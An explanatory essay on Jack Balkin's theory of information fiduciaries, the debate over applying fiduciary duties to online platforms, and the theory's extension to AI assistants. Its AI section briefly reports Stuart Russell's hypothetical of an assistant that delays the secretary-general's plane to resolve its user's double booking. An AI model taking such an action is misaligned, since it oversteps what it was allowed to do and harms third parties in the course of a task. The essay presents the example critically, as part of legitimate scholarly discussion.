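# Information fiduciaries: Jack Balkin's duty of loyalty and its extension to AI assistants

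## Balkin's proposal for companies that hold personal data, 2014 to 2016

An information fiduciary is a person or business that owes people special duties regarding what it learns about them through their relationship. Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, began popularizing the term in 2014, when he argued that American law should treat companies such as Facebook and Google somewhat as it treats doctors and lawyers. His proposal, which borrows from the much older law of fiduciaries, attracted defenders, critics and a few sponsors in Congress. It has since returned as an argument about what the providers of AI assistants owe their users.

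### What a fiduciary owes

The law makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries, which means they must act in the interest of their patient or client, the beneficiary. It imposes this duty because the beneficiary has little choice but to trust them. A patient with a worrying symptom tells her doctor things she may have told nobody else, then follows advice she has no training to check, and a client does much the same with a lawyer. A professional who was careless, talkative or secretly working for someone else could harm either of them, and neither could easily find out.

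Under the duty of care, a fiduciary must act competently and attentively in the beneficiary's affairs. The duty of confidentiality forbids the fiduciary to disclose or misuse what it learned through the relationship. The duty of loyalty, the most demanding of the three, requires the fiduciary to put the beneficiary's interests first and not to profit at her expense. Balkin (2014) described what loyalty usually involves in his first piece on the subject, a blog post titled *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*. A trustee who manages someone's money must avoid conflicts of interest, situations in which he stands to gain from a choice that may be worse for the beneficiary. He must not use the assets for his own benefit, and he may have to tell the beneficiary what he is doing with them. The ban on self-dealing guards against the danger that the trustee will use the assets to the beneficiary's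 detriment, so it applies before anyone has shown a loss.

Ordinary commerce has no such rule. A used-car dealer need not tell a buyer that the garage across the road sells the same model for less. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a trustee must meet a stricter standard than "the morals of the market place". Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, writes on his TeachPrivacy blog that this line, which he remembered from law school, first drew him to fiduciary law.

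A doctor or lawyer who breaches these duties can lose their licence to practise, and the client can sue. Sometimes the client can also sue an outsider who encouraged the breach. Solove cites *Hammonds v. Aetna*, in which a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable in 1965 for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence.

Courts have never closed the list of fiduciaries, which includes stockbrokers and corporate officers. When a new kind of relationship comes up, judges consider factors such as the gap in education and business experience between the parties and how far one entrusted its affairs to the other. Two scholars applied the concept to internet companies before Balkin did. Ian Kerr noted in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and their users have every element of a fiduciary one, and Solove argued in his 2004 book *The Digital Person* that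 companies collecting personal information should have a fiduciary relationship with the people it describes. Solove called his proposal radical because it would cover firms that collect data on people who have never dealt with them and so have entrusted them with nothing. Balkin's version is narrower on that point, and its constitutional purpose explains much of its design.

### From the doctor's office to the online service

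A traditional trustee holds money or property. In his 2014 post, Balkin supposed that the asset was instead information about the beneficiary, some of it sensitive. Lawyers, doctors and accountants had long been fiduciaries of this sort, though the name "information fiduciary" was new. They must use what they learn to the client's advantage, and a client can sue if they disclose it or use it against her.

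Balkin then compared users of online services to clients of professionals. He developed the comparison in a lecture at the University of California, Davis, in March 2015, which became a law review article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). In the abstract he posted with the draft, Balkin wrote that clients have to trust professionals because they lack the knowledge and skill to monitor them, and because professionals encourage that trust. Users are in a similar position, since companies keep their operations secret and invite people to trust them, while users cannot follow what will happen to their information later. Balkin and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain added that people depend on these companies in an essay for *The Atlantic*, *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016). They wrote that Facebook, Google and Uber have become "virtually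 indispensable", and that many people who need such services "shrug their shoulders and decide to trust them".

On Balkin's account, such a user's protection is mostly a contract. A company that deals with her at arm's length owes her only what it promised in its terms of service, the standard agreement she accepts when she signs up. Those terms often let the company change them, including the privacy provisions, after giving notice. She may hand over ten years of messages under one policy and then find the company working under another. A fiduciary duty would not depend on the terms in this way, because it holds without any promise. Courts could recognise it as part of the common law, which judges make case by case, or a legislature or agency could write it down, as they often have for the professions.

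The last step in Balkin's argument is that the law may do for users what it does for clients. Under his functional test, this depends on whether a kind of business matters enough in people's lives, and forces enough trust on them, to resemble the relationships that the law already protects. One could object that medicine and law are special because they are old and the framers of the Constitution took their duties for granted. Balkin answered that some professions and fiduciary duties arose well after 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment.

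A patient cannot judge her doctor because she never studied medicine, and more openness from the doctor would not fully solve that. Users cannot judge a social network partly because the company hides what it does. The obvious remedy for secrecy is disclosure, which is much milder than a duty of loyalty. Balkin's case therefore depends on his further claim that users would not understand the companies' practices well enough to protect themselves. That seems right for most people and most services, though he mostly asserted it without demonstrating it.

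### Why a privacy law needed a fiduciary

Balkin proposed a fiduciary duty, rather than simply a ban on misusing personal data, because of the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech and which American courts have applied to a good deal of commercial data. In *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999), a federal appeals court treated limits on the sale of telephone customers' data as limits on commercial speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and disclosure of doctors' prescription records. Balkin cited both decisions in *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age* (2018) and predicted that companies would use the same reasoning against any comprehensive privacy statute, arguing that data is speech or knowledge and that the state therefore may not restrict its use or sale. The legal scholar Eugene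 Volokh had expressed the underlying idea in 2000, when he called information privacy "a right to have the government stop you from speaking about me".

Balkin's solution depends on who is speaking and to whom they owe a duty. A stranger who learns that a shopkeeper is about to go bankrupt may well have a constitutional right to publish the fact, but the shopkeeper's lawyer or accountant generally does not, even if the words are identical. The professional relationship creates a duty that outweighs the interest in free expression, and malpractice law is not generally considered unconstitutional for enforcing that duty.

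Balkin's 2018 article, *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, restates the 2016 argument and explains the reason more fully. The First Amendment gives its strongest protection to public discourse, roughly the open exchange of views and information among citizens who meet as equals. A client's confidences and a lawyer's advice fall outside public discourse, so the state may regulate them in ways that would be unlawful for a newspaper or pamphlet. If a search engine or social network has a similar relationship with its users, the information it gathers through that relationship also falls outside public discourse, and government may reasonably limit how the company collects, analyses, uses and sells it.

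The argument therefore depends on whether a company counts as a fiduciary. Balkin conceded in the 2014 post that the First Amendment cannot itself settle this, because its protections apply only after someone has judged which social roles are enough like the old ones. If a legislature could make any business a fiduciary just by calling it one, it could easily evade the Constitution. So the analogy with doctors and lawyers has to be substantial, and where it is only partial, the First Amendment presumably allows only part of the extra regulation. In a passage of the 2016 article that Solove quotes on TeachPrivacy, Balkin claimed only that the First Amendment permits "somewhat greater regulation" of information fiduciaries than of other people and businesses.

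Balkin used the same reasoning to address a problem with government surveillance. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and whether something counts as a search often depends on whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland* that people have no such expectation in information they voluntarily give to third parties, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* explains that, under this rule, the Fourth Amendment does not prevent the government from getting access to the websites people visit, the names of those they email, the numbers they dial and their banking records.

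Balkin proposed an exception to the third-party doctrine rather than its abolition. He argued that people can reasonably expect someone who owes them a duty of confidence not to betray them to others, including the police, so a demand for sensitive data from an information fiduciary should count as a search and require a warrant. He also offered a weaker alternative, under which the government would need a sufficiently good reason. The doctrine would still apply to other third parties, and even for fiduciaries Balkin claimed protection for only "some of the information" that users share. Kiel Brennan-Marquez took a similar approach in *Fourth Amendment Fiduciaries* (2015). Under existing law, anyone who shares a secret bears the risk of misplaced trust. Brennan-Marquez accepted that rule as a default but argued that it is sometimes hard to justify.

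### How much less than a doctor

Balkin's 2014 post already made a company's duty depend on what it does for people and on the kind of dependence it encourages. He did not propose that Facebook should owe its users what a paediatrician owes a child. A company's size matters in antitrust law but does not determine whether it is an information fiduciary. A small firm may be one if it invites confidences, while market share alone or a search box on a website is not enough. Balkin also accepted that companies could keep trade secrets, and suggested that the rules on candour and self-dealing might be looser for them than for the professions.

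In the 2018 restatement, Balkin gave three reasons for the lighter duty, citing his 2016 article. First, many online companies, unlike doctors and lawyers, make their money by selling what they know about the people they serve, which lets them offer services free or cheaply. Second, search engines and social networks want people to express themselves in public as much as possible, even if some come to regret it, because this produces material to index and analyse. Third, patients expect a doctor to look out for them, for example by warning them about their diet, but hardly anyone expects this of an internet provider.

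Balkin called such companies "special-purpose information fiduciaries". Allowing them to make money from data makes the proposal practical, since a full ban on self-dealing would end much of the advertising that pays for their services. This allowance is also the part of the proposal most open to criticism. A company that earns more by learning more about its users and holding their attention longer has a standing conflict of interest with them. Khan and Pozen made that conflict central to their 2019 critique, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*.

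Above all, a company with this duty must not act like a con artist, who wins people's trust to get something from them and then works against their interests. The 2016 article also ties breach to expectations. Whether a practice is a betrayal depends on the kind of service and on "what we would reasonably consider unexpected or abusive" for such a company to do. A company can therefore breach its duty without breaking a specific promise. Showing a user an advertisement matched to her searches would probably not be a breach, but giving those searches to someone who means to harm her would be.

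A standard built on expectations may weaken as bad practice spreads. Once every company sells location data, nobody can call the sale unexpected. It would have to be ruled out as "abusive" instead, and Balkin's later comments suggest that he meant the word to cover such cases. In 2018 it emerged that some 300,000 Facebook users who took a personality quiz had opened up the data of about 87 million people, and that the data had gone on to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For Balkin the real scandal was that giving outsiders access to personal data, and using such data to manipulate people, were ordinary business practices, and he plainly did not think that this excused them. Dobkin (2018), in *Information Fiduciaries in Practice*, warned more concretely that companies will be able to use personal information to manipulate users, push agendas or discriminate without anyone noticing.

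In a passage from their *Atlantic* essay quoted in Techdirt's *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?*, Balkin and Zittrain wrote that Google Maps should not recommend a drive past an IHOP, a pancake restaurant, as the "best route" from the airport to a meeting "simply because IHOP gave it $20". Suppose the quickest route takes 25 minutes and the one past the restaurant takes 29. If the terms of service never promised the quickest route, the driver may have no contract claim, and she is unlikely ever to learn what happened. Under a duty of loyalty, the service has a conflict of interest as soon as it stands to gain from sending her one way. It breaches its duty when it lets the payment determine the route and still calls that route the best, even though she loses only four minutes. Balkin's allowance for advertising would probably cover a clearly labelled marker that the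 restaurant paid for, on a map that still showed the quickest route.

Applying the duty of loyalty to this example would also extend it beyond what most people mean by privacy. Nobody has leaked the driver's secrets, and the service has used her location and destination for roughly the purpose she gave them, but its advice wronged her. The duty would therefore have to govern what a company recommends to people as well as what it does with their records.

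### The grand bargain

The 2014 post left open how companies would come under the duty. Courts or legislatures could impose it, but Balkin foresaw difficulty in defining which future services it would cover. He took up Zittrain's suggestion that companies might accept the duty voluntarily in return for benefits such as tax incentives or legal immunities.

Zittrain set out his own case that year in The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. He began with an experiment from the day of the 2010 congressional elections, when Facebook showed tens of millions of American users a voting reminder with pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers checked names against public voting records and concluded that the reminder had brought out 60,000 voters directly and led to another 340,000 votes through its effect on friends. Zittrain pointed out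 that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. A company that sent the reminder only to supporters of its preferred candidate might swing a close election, and the people with most reason to complain would never have seen it. The threat of losing customers is a poor check here because a personalised feed, like the driver's route, has no baseline against which anyone could spot the change.

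Zittrain thought that a law directly forbidding such manipulation would be a mistake, because companies have a First Amendment right to present content as they see fit. He preferred to offer them incentives to accept a duty. Companies that accepted it would give up any personalisation that served their own ideological goals. They might also keep automatic records of when they shared a user's data or put it to a new use, and let users see a feed or a page of search results without the personalisation. A company that has agreed to a restriction in exchange for a benefit has a weaker constitutional argument that the restriction is censorship.

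The *Atlantic* essay of October 2016 turned this into a plan for legislation. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (Balkin, 2016), a post on Balkin's blog, reproduces an extract in which he and Zittrain proposed a "Digital Millennium Privacy Act". They modelled it on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields websites from liability for users' copyright infringements if they take the material down when the owner complains. Companies that signed up would accept a set of fair information practices, with guarantees of security and privacy and a duty to disclose breaches. They would promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly against users or to abuse their trust, and they would sell or pass on data only to others who had accepted similar rules. In return, federal law would override a wide range of state and local laws, and the companies would gain a safe harbour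 from uncertain liability as long as they kept to the rules. Businesses that use algorithms in finance, marketing and hiring could have the same deal.

The proposal appealed to companies because it would replace many sets of rules with one. They faced state statutes, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, and some, including Microsoft, had already signalled that they were open to a comprehensive federal law that would override conflicting state laws. Any company that preferred the existing arrangements could keep them.

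It is harder to tell how good this bargain would be for users. Balkin and Zittrain suggested that companies could gain from it even if the public gave up no privacy right that any state had recognised. That would require federal rules at least as strong as the strictest state's, and fewer companies would volunteer for stronger rules. The duty described in the 2014 post bound a company whether or not it had promised anything, but the 2016 plan let companies choose whether to accept the duty, so a company with much to gain from disloyalty could decline. Users would then have to know whether a company had accepted it. Zittrain had compared this to the choice between investment advisers, who must not put their own interests above their clients', and brokers, who at that time had no such duty yet often used titles like "financial consultant" or "wealth manager". He advised savers to ask outright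 whether the person was their fiduciary, and to leave if the answer was no.

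## Khan and Pozen's critique and the replies, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, made a public statement about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Balkin took it as an admission and titled his blog post that day *Mark Zuckerberg Announces that Facebook is an Information Fiduciary* (2018). Within weeks the idea had reached the Senate. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, suggested treating social media platforms as information fiduciaries. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the concept with Zuckerberg, a reporter for The Verge thought he "seemed to perk up". Andrew Tuch records both episodes in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021).

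### The Data Care Act

In December 2018 Schatz and 14 other Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have written Balkin's three duties into federal law. A press release from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office, *Klobuchar, Schatz, Senators Introduce Legislation to Protect Personal Data Online* (2018), describes them. The duty of care would require an online service to take reasonable steps to secure data that identifies a person, and to tell users promptly about breaches involving sensitive information. The duty of loyalty would forbid the service to use identifying data in ways that harm users. The duty of confidentiality would require it to ensure that anyone it gave the data to was also bound by the first two duties. In the 2021 version of the bill, published by the U.S. Congress, sensitive information includes facts about a person's health and the contents of private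 messages. Companies that broke the rules would face fines, according to Nextgov's *Senate Bill Would Force Companies to Safeguard Consumer Data* (2021).

This duty of loyalty is much weaker than a trustee's, because it prohibits only harmful uses. Modern Action, a website that summarises legislation, describes the current version as a ban on using or sharing data in ways that seriously harm users or would shock a reasonable person. The driver whose map routes her past a pancake restaurant, adding four minutes to her trip, would probably have no claim.

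Congress has never passed any version of the bill. Schatz reintroduced it in 2019, and BillSponsor's *Senate Bill 2961* (2019) records no Senate vote on it. He introduced it again in March 2021. The latest version dates from 18 December 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and that referral was still the last recorded action in September 2026. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570* (2025) lists twelve cosponsors, none of them Republican. Judges have not established the duty either. Harold Feld, a lawyer who favoured using the idea as a model for legislation, pointed out in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law.

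In early 2019 the proposal still seemed to be gaining support. Zuckerberg "appeared to endorse" it in an interview, according to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, was then a fellow at the institute, which campaigns against monopolies. She and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, posted a draft of their critique that February, and the *Harvard Law Review* published it later that year. They agreed with Balkin that the harms done by dominant platforms called for legal intervention. But in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, a post on Balkin's blog, Pozen (2019) called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair". Two years later Tuch found that scholars had broadly accepted the critique.

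### Shareholders and users

Khan and Pozen built their argument around Facebook. Like many large American companies, it was incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. Changes that help users often hurt shareholders. Making the site less addictive, playing down sensational posts or protecting privacy better would each threaten Facebook's profits. If the company also owed loyalty to users, its directors might have to violate one duty to fulfil the other.

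Khan and Pozen considered four ways to resolve the conflict between a duty to users and directors' duty to shareholders. Directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen thought that Delaware law ruled this out. Directors could argue that loyalty to users would be profitable in the long run, but companies like Facebook had shown no sign of believing this. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, but neither Balkin nor Zittrain had proposed that. Or the duty to users could be narrowed until it no longer threatened the firm's value. Khan and Pozen thought that supporters of the proposal had in effect chosen the last option, and they questioned what such a limited duty would accomplish.

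Tuch, who teaches corporate law at Washington University in St. Louis, replied that the argument confuses the company with its directors. Directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders. Under Balkin's proposal the company itself would owe a duty to users, so neither would have two sets of fiduciary duties. The Delaware Court of Chancery has also held that a director who causes the company to break the law is not acting loyally, even if doing so would increase profits. Even Milton Friedman, the economist who said that a business exists to increase its profits, added "so long as it stays within the rules of the game". If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, a director who deliberately ignored that obligation would also breach the duty owed to Facebook.

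Banks already owe fiduciary duties to customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Goldman Sachs, another Delaware company, manages more than a trillion dollars for customers and is a fiduciary for many of them. After the online toy shop eToys went bankrupt, it sued Goldman over the sale of its shares to the public, claiming that the bank had owed it a fiduciary duty as its adviser. New York's highest court let that claim go ahead in 2005. Tuch checked Goldman's briefs and found no mention of its directors' duties to shareholders, though on Khan and Pozen's reasoning those duties would have been a useful defence.

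Directors also risk little if they treat users better than the law requires. Courts presume that a board's decisions were honest attempts to benefit the company, a doctrine called the business judgment rule. Outside corporate takeovers, Tuch found only one decision that faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). In that case Henry Ford had testified, as few executives would, that his company existed to do good for everybody and "incidentally to make money".

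Balkin reached the same conclusion in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), where he called his model "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders. This was firmer than the view Khan and Pozen had reported a year earlier, when Balkin, in conversation with them, assumed that those duties would have to give way in important respects. In January 2020 Pozen told Andy Fitch, in the interview *They Are Not Your Fiduciaries*, that shareholders would keep winning unless a reform gave directors "no legal choice". A clear statutory duty would do that. A vague one would leave boards some discretion, which they would probably use to favor shareholders, but the same is true of any vague regulation. A later article, *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, describes this objection as only "partly addressed". Tuch's answer seems stronger than that, because he showed that the supposed contradiction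 in the law does not exist. The remaining worry is whether companies will obey.

### Earning money from surveillance

The objection to the business model would apply even if Facebook had no shareholders, because a sole owner would have the same incentive. A doctor has to hear about a symptom to treat it, but a social network can carry messages between friends without tracking them across the internet. Khan and Pozen wrote that the personal data people hand over is simply "the price Facebook has chosen to set". Patients also pay their doctors, directly or through an insurer, while Facebook's only paying customers are advertisers. The more Facebook learns about its users, the more it can charge advertisers to reach them.

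Khan and Pozen's *Symposium* (2019), a summary of their draft, added a point about consent. The beneficiary of a traditional fiduciary understands and approves the main terms of the relationship. Surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits, and that an overwhelming majority did not want personalised advertisements. Khan and Pozen concluded that such a company could hardly be a fiduciary, since fiduciary law cannot accept an arrangement that sets the fiduciary's livelihood against the beneficiary's well-being.

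Tuch replied that the law imposes fiduciary duties because people are tempted to exploit those who trust them, so a strong temptation is a reason to impose the duty. Investment banks hold client secrets that they could trade on, and they often serve clients whose interests clash. Morgan Stanley's head of mergers said, "We are all totally conflicted—get used to it." The law still makes such firms fiduciaries in much of their work. If Facebook could not meet the standard today, it would have to change, and Khan and Pozen wanted it to change anyway. At most, they had shown that a fiduciary could not sell behaviourally targeted advertising, and Facebook could still sell other kinds.

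The comparison with finance shows that the law can impose a duty of loyalty on a conflicted business, but it is weaker evidence that the duty would do much good. Tuch admitted that it was "not entirely clear" how the big financial firms had kept their business models largely intact under duties that should have disrupted them. He explained it partly by noting that clients consent to conflicts, contracts narrow the duties, and some breaches go unpunished. A corporation that hires Goldman Sachs has lawyers to read the consent form, whereas a Facebook user may click "I agree" without knowing that the company is profiling her, so her click does not show whether she accepts the conflict.

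In *Platforms as Trustees*, the legal scholar Claudia Haupt (2020) argued that digital companies "in many respects are more usefully analogized to trustees than to ...". This answers one of Khan and Pozen's objections, that Facebook supplies a communications network and brings no professional expertise to each user's affairs, because a trustee need not bring such expertise either. A trustee controls something that belongs to, or is meant to benefit, someone else, which fairly describes a company that holds large amounts of personal data. But the analogy makes the conflict over advertising worse, because the law has forbidden trustees more strictly than other fiduciaries to profit from what they hold.

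Balkin partly conceded this point. Khan and Pozen had understood him to rule out dismantling the advertising model, and his earlier writing supports that reading, but in 2020 he wrote that the fiduciary model, once in force, "will transform existing business models". The objection therefore still applies in a different form. Companies that depend on surveillance for revenue can be fiduciaries, but a duty strict enough to protect users will force many of them to earn money another way. Supporters had presented the proposal as a mild reform that the industry could accept, but that describes only a version that would leave the conflict mostly in place.

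### What a lenient duty would forbid

Targeted advertising is the main way these companies profit from what they know about their users. If the law permits it, it is hard to see what else a duty of loyalty would stop. Balkin's minimum requirement was that a company must not behave like a con artist. Pozen told Fitch that state and federal laws already prohibit unfair, deceptive and fraudulent business practices, so a new rule against con artistry would excuse all but the dominant platforms' "especially outrageous behaviors". On this view, legislators would do better to enforce existing laws.

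Balkin's best answer was that the duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty must "run with the data". A company that shares personal data would have to ensure that every recipient is equally trustworthy and legally bound by the same duties. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, Facebook would have had to bind the maker of the personality quiz before giving him anyone's data, and he would have had to bind the consultancy in turn. Each could have breached its duty without deceiving any user, so the proposal goes well beyond a ban on lying. The Data Care Act's duty of confidentiality works similarly. Balkin also wanted companies to accept duties towards anyone whose data they collect in the course of business, which brought him closer to Solove's broader proposal of 2004.

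None of this settles what a company may do with data that it keeps. Facebook can show an advertisement to anxious teenagers without giving the advertiser any names. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who had written about trust in privacy law for some years, addressed this more directly in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). They complained that companies use behavioural science to steer people and to "manufacture consent to boilerplate terms that no one reads". They proposed a duty of loyalty for any company that collects and processes human information. They took the idea from fiduciary law, where loyalty means refraining from self-dealing, but Tuch notes that they kept it distinct from Balkin's model and that users could not waive it. The bar on waiver is important because banks have relied on waivers to make their own duties less burdensome.

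Solove wrote on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally". He had wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law to privacy, not apply its old rules directly. This is a reasonable defence of his own work and of Richards and Hartzog's, but it helps Balkin less, because his constitutional argument needs companies to resemble real fiduciaries fairly closely. Khan and Pozen's objection therefore holds against the 2016 version. Later versions avoid it to the extent that they prohibit conduct that existing consumer law permits. The Data Care Act, with its test of serious harm or shock, does so only modestly.

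### Enforcement and the First Amendment

A duty also needs someone to enforce it. The grand bargain of 2016 would have replaced many state laws with a single federal scheme. Pozen called it "a raw deal for the public" because state attorneys general had done much of the privacy enforcement and California had passed a sweeping law of its own. A more basic problem is that users rarely see a betrayal happen, so they cannot easily sue over it. Tuch replied that legislators could raise the penalties or the chance of detection, as they can for any rule that companies are tempted to break. In 2020 Balkin proposed a more specific remedy, giving regulators the right to inspect companies' algorithms to enforce privacy, consumer protection and competition law. An inspector might then find that a payment had changed a driver's route, even if the driver never noticed.

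Balkin thought the main benefit of his theory was that government may regulate a fiduciary's use of information more freely than a stranger's. Pozen called this "a First Amendment fantasy". He relied on *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled for pregnancy centres that objected to notices California required them to post. The Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. Pozen added that even in the cases most helpful to Balkin, courts stressed the close personal relationship between a fiduciary and a beneficiary, which Facebook does not have with billions of people.

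The decision weakens Balkin's argument but does not defeat it. The Court accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech, citing malpractice law as an example. A rule against leaking or exploiting a client's secrets is closer to malpractice law than to a compulsory notice on a clinic wall. It is uncertain whether a court would extend that reasoning from lawyers to social networks, and the personal nature of the older relationships is a real obstacle.

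Tuch pointed out in one reply that when a statute declares a relationship fiduciary, nobody needs to prove that it resembles medicine or law. That is correct for ordinary legislation, but his reply makes the obstacle larger, because the constitutional benefit, as Balkin had conceded, depends on a genuine resemblance. A legislature that imposes the duty without establishing that resemblance cannot rely on the analogy to defend the duty in court.

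By 2020 Balkin had another constitutional argument. American law shields online services from liability for most of what their users post, and he argued that this immunity is broader than the First Amendment requires. Government could therefore treat it as a subsidy and attach conditions to it. To keep it, companies would have to accept fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to their services if those applications accept the same duties, and open their algorithms to regulators. Zittrain had suggested trading legal immunity for loyalty years before, but Balkin proposed to use an immunity that the companies already had and badly wanted to keep. This argument depends much less on whether Facebook is like a doctor, but it has its own risks, because courts limit the government's power to attach conditions to a benefit when those conditions burden speech.

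### Market power

Khan and Pozen's last objection was that discussing loyalty would lead legislators to neglect other reforms. They traced many of the harms to Facebook's business model combined with its market dominance, and a duty owed to each user does not reduce that dominance. They feared that the fiduciary idea would encourage "an enervating complacency" about platform power and "cannibalize rather than complement" stronger reforms. Pozen told Fitch that Zuckerberg's interest in the idea should alone give pause to anyone who wanted to keep the option of breaking up Facebook.

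Khan and Pozen preferred to compare large platforms to railways or telephone networks, and the mass collection of data to pollution. Under the first comparison, the law can require a platform to serve everyone on equal terms, limit the other businesses it may enter, or create a public alternative. Under the second, the law can tax data collection and make companies pay for "spills". Both comparisons deal with harm to the public as well as to the individual user. A user may be content with how a company treats her even though its treatment of users as a whole damages local news or an election, and a duty of loyalty to her does not address that damage.

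Balkin agreed that his model was no substitute for antitrust law and said that reformers should pursue several kinds of reform. He warned that competition alone might make privacy worse, because three small social networks competing for the same advertisers may watch people at least as closely as one large network does. He also demanded that companies open their services to other applications, which would counter their market power by making it easier for users to leave.

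Balkin's reply shows that the two kinds of reform are compatible, which Pozen had already accepted "in theory". Pozen's doubt was political, because he thought that a reform that appealed to people for its light touch would use up the willingness to pass anything tougher. Tuch set this argument aside, and events since then have hardly tested it. The federal government sued Google and Facebook under the antitrust laws in late 2020, while the idea of information fiduciaries was still popular in Congress, so discussing the proposal evidently did not prevent tougher action. Congress never enacted the proposal, so nobody can say what effect that would have had.

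## Who would owe the duty when the service is an AI assistant

Balkin applied his idea to artificial intelligence before the first bill on information fiduciaries reached Congress. In October 2016, the month his *Atlantic* essay with Zittrain appeared, he gave a lecture at Ohio State University that became the essay *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, which he summarised on his blog, Balkinization.

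### Laws for the people behind the robots

Balkin proposed three laws for the people and organisations that use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, which were programmed into the robots themselves. The first makes the operators of robots, algorithms and AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user) information fiduciaries, with special duties of good faith and fair dealing towards their users, clients and customers. The second gives private businesses that are not information fiduciaries some duties towards the general public. The third forbids "algorithmic nuisance", the use of superior information and computing power to push the costs of a business onto everyone else. Balkin compared this to pollution, and Khan and Pozen later made the same comparison for mass data collection.

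Balkin aimed these laws at people to avoid what he called the homunculus fallacy, the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program. The important point for him was that businesses and governments use such programs to exercise power over other people.

Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, took the opposite view and proposed assigning fiduciary responsibilities to AI entities themselves, such as AI board members, robotic financial advisers and AI healthcare providers. But an AI system is not a legal person and has no assets, so a user who won a case against one would collect nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, places the duty on companies for this reason. Nearly everyone else in this debate also places it on companies, though they disagree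 about which ones.

### Loyalty as a selling point

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, asked what a loyal assistant would be like and why a company might want to build one. They were writing about Siri, Alexa and their competitors, which seemed to work for the user while also collecting data and promoting particular products. They called an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones clear, and puts the user's interests first. They thought disclosure alone would not be enough, because companies would either bury the notices in terms nobody reads or issue so many that users ignored them.

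They expected loyalty to be good for business, because people would tell an assistant more if they trusted it, which would help it serve them better and earn more trust. They even thought that an AI assistant could be more loyal than a doctor, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. That is true of the software, but the company running it has revenue to protect, and they accepted that much would depend on the business model.

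An assistant can also be too loyal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a user who has accidentally booked dinner with the secretary-general on the user's own wedding anniversary. The assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues replied that true loyalty includes the user's own manners and regard for other people, with some hard ethical limits. They admitted that this would not restrain a user who had no such regard.

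The commercial argument has a weakness that Zittrain had noticed in social networks. A user sees only the recommendation she gets, so she cannot easily tell a loyal assistant from one that just claims to be loyal. An honest company may therefore gain nothing from its restraint. Aguirre and colleagues partly allowed for this, since they saw a marketing advantage only if companies implemented loyalty "in a trustworthy manner", preferably under clear regulation.

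### The same standard as a human

Four years later, Balkin returned to the legal question with Ian Ayres, a colleague at Yale, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what a person intended. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape liability by using one in place of an employee. Ayres and Balkin proposed judging the use of AI by objective standards of conduct instead. The standard would usually be reasonable care, but a company that uses AI to perform a fiduciary's functions would have to meet the high standard that the law sets for human fiduciaries, and to train and maintain the program accordingly.

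Suppose an investment firm replaces its advisers with a chatbot. A client tells the chatbot she will need her savings in two years, and it recommends a fund that charges heavily for early withdrawal and pays the firm a commission. The firm could not defend itself by saying the chatbot had no intent to harm her. In this scheme, the firm owes the duty to the client. The program takes the place of the firm's employee, so nobody has to decide whether software can be loyal.

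This works well for a firm that was a fiduciary before it installed the software, but it does not settle whether a company that never employed an adviser becomes a fiduciary when people start asking its chatbot about their pensions.

### From collecting data to acting for the user

That gap matters more now that people use AI for help with their health. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke, wrote, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Solove quoted her with approval in *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, on TeachPrivacy, after OpenAI and Anthropic launched features that let their chatbots analyse a person's medical records. He argued that technology companies should be information fiduciaries, most of all when people use AI for healthcare or therapy. Erickson (2026) made a similar case to software designers in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, offering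 "fiduciary design" as a guiding principle for conversational AI.

Khan and Pozen object that Facebook, unlike a doctor, does not need the data it collects. That objection is much weaker for an AI assistant, which cannot explain a blood test without seeing the results. The user discloses them for the same reason she would show them to a doctor, and she may be just as unable to check the answer.

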